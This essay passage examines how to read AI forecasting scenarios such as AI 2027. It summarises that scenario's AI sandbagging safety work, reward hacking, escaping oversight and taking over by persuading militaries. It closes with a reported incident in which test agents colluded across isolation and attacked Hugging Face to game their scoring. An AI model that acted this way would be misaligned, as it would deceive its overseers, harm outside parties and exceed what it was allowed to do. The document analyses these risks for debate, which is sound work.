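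The AI Futures Project regards passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for a good plan. Failing is more informative than passing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that competent writers can produce a plausible success story for 95% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that the plan is good by about 1.6 (95/60), while failing divides them by eight (5/40).

The project also warns that writing a detailed scenario can make its writers too confident in it. One reader of the post pointed out that leaders often act on impulse and against their country's interests. AI Futures Project replied that a plan that depends on such behavior needs an argument that the behavior will occur. Another reader said that scenario writers assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause. A writer can answer this objection only by showing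 in the story who gives the order and why anyone obeys it.

People with different worldviews may also disagree about which story a policy has to work in. The project doubts that making AI companies legally liable for harm would help much in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain suspects that its AI is misaligned but has a Chinese rival two months behind. A reader who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a story in which the courts still work and the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, and the project accepts that this may be a fair reply. Readers can agree more easily on the gap in the project's plan for a pause, because rivals who can't check on each other have a reason to cheat whether the danger is an AI seizing power or a criminal using one.

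## Whether the authors of a scenario assert what it says

The AI Futures Project used its story about a pause to test a plan, but it published *AI 2027* as a forecast. *AI 2027* will be wrong if AI progress stalls for twenty years, while the pause story won't be wrong just because no government ever tries the plan. Before asking whether a scenario is true, a reader therefore needs to know which parts of it the authors want her to believe.

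### What an assertion commits a writer to

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared two opening passages. One came from a New York Times article by Eileen Shanahan about officials who had rejected a proposal by President Nixon. The other came from a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White potters around a Dublin garden in April 1916. Both women used ordinary words with their ordinary meanings, but only Shanahan made assertions. For John Searle, this means that she had to follow four rules:

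1. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes.
2. She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
3. It must not already be obvious to both her and her readers.
4. She commits herself to believing it.

A reader can complain that Shanahan got her news story wrong, had too little evidence, stated the obvious or lied. None of these complaints makes sense as a response to Murdoch's sentences about her lieutenant. Searle says that Murdoch was pretending to make assertions, as someone playing charades might pretend to be Nixon without meaning to fool anybody. She was not lying, because the rules of assertion that a liar breaks are suspended by a convention that novelists and readers share.

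Whether a text is fiction depends on what its author intends to do with it, not on its wording, since the same sentence could appear in a newspaper or a novel. Graphs, footnotes and suspense therefore don't determine whether a scenario is a forecast or fiction.

Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if Chase-White never existed. But if Sherlock Holmes went from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake, because his London is the real London. These commitments also vary by genre, so a science fiction writer can send a character to an invisible planet in a microsecond, but Conan Doyle could not.

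### Whether novels contain real assertions

Searle thought that some sentences in novels are genuine assertions. His example is the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where Tolstoy says that happy families are all happy in the same way. On this "patchwork" view, a novel mixes assertions with pretended ones. *Fiction as a defeater* (Stokke 2025) describes two alternatives. Kathleen Stock holds that every sentence in a novel is fictional and that some are also assertions. Others, including Andreas Stokke and Neri Marsili, deny that novels contain any assertions.

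Whether novelists assert what their novels say affects whether we can accuse them of lying. Thomas Dixon's early twentieth-century novels romanticized the Ku Klux Klan, and some commentators think he deliberately included historical falsehoods. If novels can contain assertions, he may have lied. Marsili (2024), in *Fictions that don't tell the truth*, concludes that novelists can mislead readers but never lie to them. He rejects the idea that any false statement meant to deceive is a lie, because it implies that Chuck Palahniuk lied in *Fight Club*. The narrator describes meeting a man called Tyler on a beach, and readers learn much later that the two are the same person. Palahniuk deceived readers to set up a twist, which nobody would call lying.

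In an earlier paper, Marsili (2023) argues that a fiction writer can indirectly communicate that what he recounts is true, much as a speaker can hint at something without stating it. So even if Marsili is right that a novel contains no assertions, calling a book a novel doesn't free its author from all responsibility for what readers come to believe.

### When a reader can take a novelist's word

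Testimony is an assertion that a speaker or writer offers for others to believe on that person's word. Stacie Friend (2023) argues in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding* that novels can contain testimony. Mario Vargas Llosa based *The War of the End of the World* on a journalist's history of a rebellion in Brazil, and both writers describe the outlaws who raided the region's villages. If readers can learn about the outlaws from the journalist's word, Friend sees no reason why they can't learn about them from Vargas Llosa's.

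Readers also learn things that a novelist never meant to tell them. In *Truth and Trust in Fiction*, Ichino and Currie (2017) mention a sentence in which Anna Karenina sees Alexey ringing the front doorbell. A reader can infer that Russia had doorbells in the nineteenth century, although Tolstoy was only setting a scene. In *Learning from Fiction*, Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) compare this kind of learning to concluding that it is raining because someone takes an umbrella. That person has not told you anything, but you are relying on them to know about the weather.

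Like Lewis, Friend thinks the world of a story matches the real one unless something in the text or its genre rules that out. Readers apply this subject by subject, so a reader of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* can disbelieve in the ghost and still learn about the history of slavery. Friend thinks beliefs formed this way are justified if the reader has good reason to treat the book as accurate on that subject and no reason to distrust the author. Michael Crichton's *State of Fear*, a thriller about a conspiracy among climate scientists, fails this test for anyone who knows how unreliable Crichton was about the climate.

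Stokke thinks readers need more than this. In A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book*, the narrator mentions that the Fabian Society branched out of another group in 1884. That is correct, and Byatt would have written 1885 if the records had given that year. But Stokke argues that a reader with no other evidence is not justified in believing it, because its appearance in a novel is itself a reason for doubt. Knowing other things, such as that the book is a historical novel and that the Fabians existed, usually removes the doubt. Ordinary testimony is different, because being told something is not in itself a reason to doubt it.

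In practice, Friend and Stokke both direct the reader to information about how the author worked, which is often missing. Friend (2014), in *Believing in Stories*, warns that fictional texts usually mix truth with falsehood and that people rarely vet them for accuracy. Ichino and Currie are more pessimistic. They think readers' inferences are precarious, especially inferences about values, which readers have little hope of checking independently. Trust can make people's word more reliable in other settings, but they doubt that it has much of this effect between novelists and readers.

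The 1964 film *Fail Safe* shows that a story's value as evidence can depend on its author's accuracy. In the film, American bombers attack the Soviet Union by accident despite the safeguards meant to prevent it. Currie and colleagues point out that if the film had represented the safeguards fairly, it could have given viewers reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had believed. But it is widely accepted that the filmmakers got the procedures wrong, and viewers could not have discovered this by watching more carefully.

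### How the authors of *AI 2027* made and labeled it

*AI 2027* is a detailed, dated story of the future that its authors offer as a guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the darker ending, they added a more hopeful one based on roughly the same premises. Scott Alexander rewrote the scenario, and they jokingly credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

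When its authors call the story a best guess, they are asserting something about what they believe. They would be lying if they privately thought another story, told in as much detail, was more likely. They are committed to having reasons for preferring this story to others, but not to the claim that these events will happen.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors also stand behind some parts of their scenario more firmly than others. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Daniel Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun that he thought an early draft had SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, becoming law. The bill failed, and the final version of the scenario has essentially no meaningful regulation. They also asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 election, found that nobody knew, and picked a winner anyway. A reader who applies Searle's test should treat a wrong election winner as a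 much smaller mistake than a wrong account of AI research.

The year in the title has caused the most confusion. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% after that. 2027 is the most likely single year, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2030. A story has to put the event in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But many readers probably took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI by 2027, which has only a 20% chance in this example.

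### A recommendation and a warning

The same team published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it Plan A because it describes what they think should happen, not what will. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. However, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site says that the later effects of the plan are predictions. The team is therefore asserting that if governments carried out this plan, roughly these effects would follow. Nobody will be able to score that prediction unless governments try the plan.

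Authors can also disclaim prediction altogether. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it introduced as "a scenario, not a prediction". The text is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of American shares, has lost 38% of its value (summarized in Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). Share prices fell the week the scenario came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

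Prices fall for many reasons, and the word "may" allows for causes other than the memo. Even if the memo did contribute, investors need not have mistaken it for a forecast. If it made them notice a danger they had overlooked, and they gave a 38% fall a 2% chance, that alone would justify a drop of about 0.8% in share prices. Some investors may have sold only because they expected others to panic. Others may have ignored the label, as many of Green and Brock's readers seem to have done with the murder story. We can't tell from the fall in prices which of these happened.

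Some of Citrini's critics treated the memo as a forecast. Analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario. Citrini had not claimed certainty, but it hoped to prepare readers for a possible danger, which commits it to claiming that the danger is real. Citadel Securities had a better objection to that claim. It argued that if companies tried to replace workers so quickly, demand for computing power would raise its price until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks, which would slow the replacement.

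| Scenario | What its authors stand behind | What would show that they were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | This was the most likely story they could write in such detail | AI progress and people's reactions to it differ broadly from the story |
| *AI 2040* | Governments should adopt the plan, and it would have roughly these effects | Governments adopt it and the effects are very different |
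| Citrini's memo | These events could happen and deserve more attention | One of the necessary steps is impossible or extremely unlikely |
| An ordinary thriller about AI | Some background facts, such as where a real building is | A background fact is wrong |

### Marcus's charge and Kokotajlo's reply

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* belongs in the last row. He calls it fiction, written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", and compares its graphs and citations to the kind of thing Crichton liked to write. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he looked for places where storytelling covers a gap in the argument.

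In the story, an AI called Agent-2 improves every day because data centers produce training data for it around the clock. Gary Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He objects that nobody knows how to produce reliable data on questions such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. Readers learn about Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, partly through a briefing for the president, which Marcus regards as a way to avoid explaining how Agent-3 works. He praises an appendix on when AI might outperform the best programmers. But he complains that the story never conveys that all the forecasters in the appendix allowed for dates much later than 2027, even beyond 2050, and that only one gave 2027 even odds.

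Kokotajlo has answered the general charge that *AI 2027* is "just sci-fi", though not Marcus by name. He says the team chose events because they seemed likely, with no particular lesson in mind, and he estimated that the work took five people more than half a year. That is a good reply to the charge that they were only pretending to forecast. Marcus suspects that they set out to make one nightmare vivid, though he admits this is a guess. The team also ran 25 war games, which it would hardly have needed if that were its only aim.

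The reply does not address Marcus's complaints about evidence. By Searle's rules, an assertion without enough evidence is defective, but it is still an assertion. Fiction doesn't need evidence, so nobody complains that Murdoch gave none for Chase-White's garden. When Marcus asks for causal mechanisms and the probabilities of other outcomes, he is treating *AI 2027* as a forecast and finding it a poor one. "Poor forecast" therefore describes his case more accurately than "fiction", and later events can test that charge.

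Alexander's rewriting could have misled readers even if he changed none of the events. A scene in the White House can lead a reader to accept a step that she would have questioned in a technical report. To check, she could read the team's research supplements on the steps that Marcus names and see whether they contain the missing explanation.

### Whether the authors retreat to fiction

Critics may also worry that scenario writers claim the authority of a forecast to get attention, then say the scenario was only a story when someone challenges them. Sun cites Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, who argue that *AI 2027* uses its writers' credentials to make doom seem inevitable, and a blogger called titotal, who argues that errors in the team's model created an illusion of certainty. The site does present the credentials prominently, including Kokotajlo's successful earlier predictions and Eli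 Lifland's first place on a forecasting leaderboard.

Some later statements by Kokotajlo and colleagues sound like a retreat, but the uncertainty they express was not new. Kokotajlo admitted to Sun that the exact scenario was extremely unlikely, and a note about the most likely year came more than seven months after publication. The site describes the story as "one of many possible futures" and the attempt to predict such events as "an impossible task", and Marcus had found the wide range of dates in the appendix before the note appeared. These caveats were much less visible than the year in the title.

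More recently, the team has described *AI 2027* in firmer terms. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project writes that it had predicted the race between AI companies would lead to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". This presents the scenario as a prediction rather than as fiction. But it is a stronger claim than a best guess about one of many futures, so a critic could fairly ask which of the two claims the team wants to be held to.

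Admitting in advance that a detail is uncertain is very different from dropping a claim after it fails. The best way to tell which a team is doing is to see whether it counts its own misses.

### Scoring a forecast without trusting its authors

A skeptic like Karl may doubt both the authors' judgment and their honesty. Dated claims are useful to him because he can check them without relying on either. For example, he can look up OpenAI's revenue without trusting Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks so few people write scenarios partly because others can later criticize them for the predictions they wrote down.

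Past successes are weaker evidence if readers heard of a forecaster only because he succeeded. In his 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo foresaw American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But if 100 people wrote scenarios and each had a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, about five would. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it became famous before most of its dates arrived.

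In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the story's first months with what had happened. They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on the things they could measure, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
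| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of a leading AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI can do with 80% reliability | A central path from the team's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

An error in the graph that the team first published complicates the last row. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures.

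The 65% is the pace of real progress relative to the story's, not the share of predictions that came true. At that pace, an event the story places 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months. The story's leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence, set in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, they added that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, though that analysis was preliminary.

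They were grading their own work, so Karl should look at the choices they made. Averaging all the individual predictions would have given 75% in February, but they preferred to average by category, which gave the lower figure. They were more generous with predictions that had no numbers. For example, the story has coding agents taking instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. The graders did not think this had happened especially often, but they judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct because people were using agents more independently.

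Whether 65% is a good result depends on what other people would have predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Suppose Karl had expected a quarter of the pace in *AI 2027*. The February figure of 65% was slightly closer to the story's pace than to his forecast, and the July figure of 75% was much closer. But if he had expected 70% just by extending existing trends, he has little reason from the grading to think that the team knows something he doesn't.

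A correct prediction is also weaker evidence of foresight if it helped cause the event. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will use *AI 2027* to raise money from investors and go faster. He thinks they would have found other arguments without it, so the effect is probably small.

### The November 2026 update

The team's view changed again on November 10, 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. On that measure, real progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

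All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

If METR is right, a part of the story that had looked too fast is now slightly too slow, and skeptics who dismissed it as fantasy should take that seriously. But the result surprised the team too. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a multiplier of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. Their story matched events better than their later model did, and they haven't settled on why the model was wrong. Karl might give them credit for the story without putting much trust in their next calculation.

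The estimate is also uncertain. It concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. It does not replace the earlier grading, in which the average across many measures was still behind the story in July. Picking the best-looking measure after the fact can make almost any forecast seem accurate, so Karl and Ruth should agree now on which measures they will use for the predictions about 2027.

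### What a good record on AI progress supports

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded only predictions from the part of the story before it splits into two endings. Within the story, those results are therefore equally likely whether it ends in extinction or survival (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The record can still support a takeover by making powerful AI more likely. Karl's four steps were AI that can outplan people (60%), dangerous goals that its developers fail to correct (20%), access to enough factories, robots or weapons (25%), and taking control before people can stop it (20%). Suppose the record persuades him to raise the first figure to 90%:

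0.90 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.009, or 0.9%

Including the 0.4% he had set aside for other routes, his total rises from 1% to 1.3%. He could accept nearly everything the team has said about the speed of AI progress and still think a takeover very unlikely. The total would rise further if he also decided that faster progress leaves people less time to correct or stop a dangerous AI, but that would be a separate judgment.

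Currie and colleagues make a similar distinction about Hilary Mantel's Tudor novels, which readers can trust about Anne Boleyn's execution but not about her malice, because her motives are unclear from the records. Similarly, Kokotajlo and colleagues have earned some trust about revenue and the speed of progress, but not yet about what a superhuman AI would want.

Some of their other predictions bear more directly on a takeover, such as OpenBrain continuing despite signs that its AI has been lying, and the government then giving the system to its military. Karl could write down now how likely he thinks each event is. If they happened, he might raise his second and third figures to 50% each. With the first at 90%, the four steps would then multiply to 4.5%, and his total would be 4.9%. The last step, whether people could stop such an AI in time, would remain untested until one tried to take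 control.

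## What AI takeover scenarios show to readers who reject the risk argument

Karl doubts some steps of *AI 2027* more than others. Other skeptics reject the story's basic premise that a sufficiently intelligent system will soon overcome almost any obstacle. The best-known statement of their view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared.

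### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long chain of causes between a more capable AI and any effect on society. A company has to turn a model into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws often have to change. Any of these stages can be slow. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not replacing it are enormous.

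In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI does good or harm only once people use it, so people have many chances to influence the result. An AI could not remove the limits on its power by redesigning itself, because many of those limits lie outside it. They therefore think that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this view. They expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so for them news of fast progress has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

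A reader who finds their economic argument convincing can still doubt their separate argument about safety. They think people can control AI systems without first aligning them with the goals their developers intend, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor have recently given more weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2025 they barely discussed it and wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls their framework correct unless self-improvement or something like it causes a break with the past. He still denies that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will study self-improvement and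 the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They want alignment to be one defense among many, and the central defense to become resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

### Four claims the ending needs

The darker ending of *AI 2027* depends on four claims, and its authors support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Support in *AI 2027* | Could a skeptic accept it? |
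|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Data, a method of calculation and a wide margin of error | Yes, at least for the sake of argument |
| AI systems acquire goals their developers did not intend | A mechanism and some experiments, but the particular goals are a guess | Yes, if the goals are narrow |
| Oversight fails to stop them | A plausible motive, but the decisive vote could go either way | Yes, for one company |
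| The systems can win | Rough calculations about factories, and almost nothing about the final attack | Mostly no |

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect of AI on research with a multiplier. If it is 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In their story, the multiplier rises from 3 in January 2027 to 10 in June and about 50 in September. They start from METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. For the later stages, they estimate how long human researchers would need to reach each one, then shorten the time to allow for help from AI.

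AI 2027 includes limits on how fast progress can go. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from added computing power, which automated researchers don't speed up, so making algorithms improve four times as fast only doubles the overall pace. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 think 50 times as fast as people, but they spend much of their time waiting for computers to run experiments. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the changes of 2027 could happen up to five times more slowly or quickly. A skeptic can question any of these figures, but they can be checked, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not originally base their view on them.

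The story attributes its AI's unintended goals to how companies train AI. Trainers can check whether an AI is honest only on a fairly narrow range of questions. Everywhere else, they reward it for seeming to succeed. Agent-4 therefore comes to want success at tasks and treats honesty as a CEO might treat an annoying regulation. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite real cases, including an OpenAI model that wrote "let's hack" before cheating its grading system. Such cases are evidence that training can produce behavior nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that an AI would develop a lasting aim to gain power, with no concern for people.

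Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that there is "no consensus" about which goals such systems would have, and that they chose one hypothesis to keep the story concrete. They also think it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about humans to some extent. If it did, it might still take control, but it would have a reason not to kill everyone.

In the story's darker ending, oversight fails even though people notice the warning signs. An older AI finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been holding back on purpose. Researchers write a memo, someone leaks it to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its members know that the evidence is circumstantial and that a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the hopeful ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow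 down because of public pressure and its own fears. But the public is just as angry before the vote in the darker ending, so the story gives little reason to expect one result over the other.

A skeptic could easily believe that one company would take such a risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know why no other defense worked. *AI 2027* covers Congress and the courts mainly in a footnote, describing them as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president.

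In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-5 defeats humanity because governments give it power, not through intelligence alone. At the end of 2027, people could probably still shut down Agent-5, which its predecessor, Agent-4, designed to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. By the end of 2028, the factories there make a million robots a month.

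Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the growth of these factories to the Second World War, when countries converted civilian industry to military production, and assume that superintelligent managers could convert industry about five times as fast. They also calculate that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They claim surprisingly little about persuasion, writing that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. It is hard to believe that an AI with only a lobbyist's skill could get generals to give up human control of weapons.

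The story describes the last attack in only a couple of sentences, and Kaveh's question about how the pathogens escape detection remains open. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) accepts the story's technology for the sake of argument, but objects that only one side can use it. If AI can design new weapons by 2030, people should have new defenses too. But in the story, Consensus-1 has replaced both countries' leading systems by then, so people would rely on their attacker to run those defenses. The objection works if some capable AI remains outside Consensus-1's control, which seems more likely in a world with many AI companies.

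### Where the two sides part

*AI 2027* lets a skeptic check whether people who fear a takeover have a consistent idea of how software could defeat an army. He can assume its premises and ask whether the ending follows. If governments let a hostile AI run their weapons and factories, it is easy to see how they could lose. Karl can accept this and keep his estimate at 1%, because a consistent view can still be false.

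He can also see where he stops agreeing with the story. In 2026, bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow the US Defense Department's adoption of AI. Two years later, the military is putting Agent-5 into its weapons, and whole industrial zones operate without red tape. Fear of China has overcome the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The title of Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, sums up his side of this disagreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues could accept the title and reply that frightened governments would give AI the power.

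The remaining question is whether rivalry would make governments drop their usual caution within a year or two, which is narrower than the question of whether AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor write that human choices make radically different futures possible, including the one in *AI 2027*, so they do not rule this out.

Kokotajlo and colleagues invite critics of *AI 2027* to write their own scenario, branching off wherever the story first seems to go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have declined such requests. They say 2027 will be much like 2025, and when people ask about 2035 or 2045, they reply that scenario forecasting makes sense only within the worldview behind *AI 2027*. They have some evidence that scenarios predict society poorly, which matters here because the handover of power in *AI 2027* is a prediction about society. By their account, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was "eerily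 accurate" about technology but did not get even the overall direction of social change right, as he conceded to one of them.

The two sides can still make different bets without agreeing to write scenarios.

| Observation | Expected in *AI 2027* | Expected if AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| How soon armed forces let a new AI run weapons without human approval | Within months, if a rival seems close | Slowly, after organizations and rules have changed |
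| How well AI forecasts events such as elections | Much better than any human | Not meaningfully better than trained teams with simple software |
| How well AI persuades people to act against their own interests | Much better than any human | Not meaningfully better than trained people |

Even these bets need careful wording. Scott Alexander objected to the prediction about elections, arguing that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so they are unlikely to be close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point, which was about people with good data and tools, and about how predictable elections are for anyone. Before betting, the two sides would have to agree on which tools the human team may use.

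Suppose Karl is 90% confident in the normal technology view and gives the other 10% to the view behind *AI 2027*. He thinks the chance of armed forces giving a new AI control of weapons within a year is 5% on the first view and 40% on the second. If it happened, his confidence in the normal technology view should fall to 53%. If it didn't, his confidence should rise to only 93%, because he had expected that result. A reader who knows these numbers in advance can't easily explain the event away.

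### What the story leaves unsupported

None of this gives Karl the probability of the ending. The story also can't support a premise that its writers had to assume. Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings, and the safer AI that replaces it in the hopeful ending is misaligned at first too. Kokotajlo and colleagues made one guess and used it throughout, so a reader who sees misalignment every time may wrongly feel that it is nearly certain. From both endings, Karl learns only what he could have learned from one, that the writers find misalignment plausible. To find out whether they are right, he has to look at the experiments they cite.

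### Whether a story can support any conclusion

Critics of narrative arguments point out that anyone can answer a story with another that ends differently. If writers can produce a coherent story for any conclusion, the existence of one is not evidence for its ending. *AI 2027*, for example, reaches both extinction and survival from roughly the same premises.

This objection is right about endings, but some endings require much stranger assumptions than others. A writer who wanted an AI to conquer the world from a single laptop would have to invent a long series of implausible events. *AI 2027* assumes a reckless company and two frightened governments, which most skeptics have seen before, but it also assumes superintelligence and a pathogen that nobody detects, which would be new to them. Readers who ignore how the stories end can still learn something by comparing what each writer had to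 assume.

Changing the ending can also show how much depends on a single step. Besides a different vote, the hopeful ending requires the company to bring in dozens of outside experts, catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another, build a new AI that reasons in readable English, and take over most of the computing power of its American rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this was the most likely way for people to stay in control from that point. A skeptic who finds a much easier way has found a weakness in their view.

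### Whether scenarios make an outcome look inevitable

Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang object that *AI 2027* leaves the impression that doom is inevitable. A story can follow only one path at a time, so choices that people could have made differently may look settled. Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they wrote two endings, explored many other branches, and said they are "not particularly attached" to this one.

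Having two endings answers the charge that the scenario assumes doom better than the charge that it assumes superintelligence. Both endings include a race between the United States and China, AI far beyond human ability by 2028, and an economy run by robots. They differ mainly in whom the AI serves. Neither offers much to a reader who thinks people could decide not to build such a system.

A reader can correct for this by marking each point where someone might have chosen differently. In the darker ending, for example, China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans support talks, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. The story spends only a few lines on this decision, but a different president might well have accepted. A reader can also change a premise, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*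 (2026) does by giving the leading company two American competitors only a month behind it.

Even if *AI 2027* makes the race look more certain than it is, that is not evidence that the race will stop. Competition may be hard to escape, but showing that requires an argument about what companies and governments would lose by slowing down.

### Applying the same tests to a reassuring story

Suppose Karl writes a story set in 2035, in which AI can outplan any general. The army spends six years testing it and keeps people in charge of every weapon. Insurers refuse to cover companies that don't monitor their systems. One AI tries to copy itself onto a bank's computers, but the bank's security software stops it. Nothing terrible happens, and readers may find the story more believable than *AI 2027* because it is closer to the life they know.

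Karl's story depends on armed forces adopting AI slowly even when a rival moves faster. He can cite air traffic control as an example of slow adoption, but air traffic controllers are not racing an enemy. The story also depends on ordinary security stopping a very capable AI, and for this he relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's judgment that control is not hard. Finally, it depends on every dangerous attempt failing, but Karl describes only one attempt, which fails.

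Ruth can learn from Karl's story that his view is coherent and that they disagree about how armies behave under pressure. Its peaceful ending gives her no reason to lower her estimate of the chance of a takeover from 30%. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* deserves the same caution, because the desired outcome, human control, was chosen first and the path to it was worked out afterward.

### Whether "that is science fiction" is a good objection

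As Yudkowsky argued, "that is science fiction" is a good reply to someone who cites *The Terminator* as evidence, because filmmakers and novelists usually choose their plots to entertain. The reply is also reasonable when a story depends on a device that breaks the laws of physics.

Readers may also be right to suspect a plot that is too neat. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people just when they have become rich, healthy and trusting, the kind of reversal audiences expect from a tragedy. But Kokotajlo and colleagues give a reason for the timing: the longer the AI waits, the more power it has and the surer it is to win. A critic has to show that this reason is bad, because dramatic events can also happen in reality.

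Sounding like science fiction is a weak general objection to a surprising prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the AI systems of 2022 would have seemed like science fiction in 2012. However, they mention only examples that came true. Flying cars also sounded like science fiction for decades, and *AI 2027* mentions them only in a joke about the investor Peter Thiel finally getting one. Judging the objection requires counting the failures too. If, for example, 90% of failed predictions and 60% of successful ones had sounded like science fiction, the trait would be 1.5 times as common among the failures. It would then lower a prediction's probability from 30% to about 22%, which is too small a drop to justify dismissing the prediction.

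Fiction may also influence how AI behaves. Companies train AI on huge amounts of text, including stories about rebellious machines, and Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that this is why AI behavior sometimes resembles science fiction clichés. A similarity between a film and a real incident might therefore come from imitation rather than the filmmakers' foresight, though the incident would be no less harmful.

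### A real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for another way to pass. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. METR found that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

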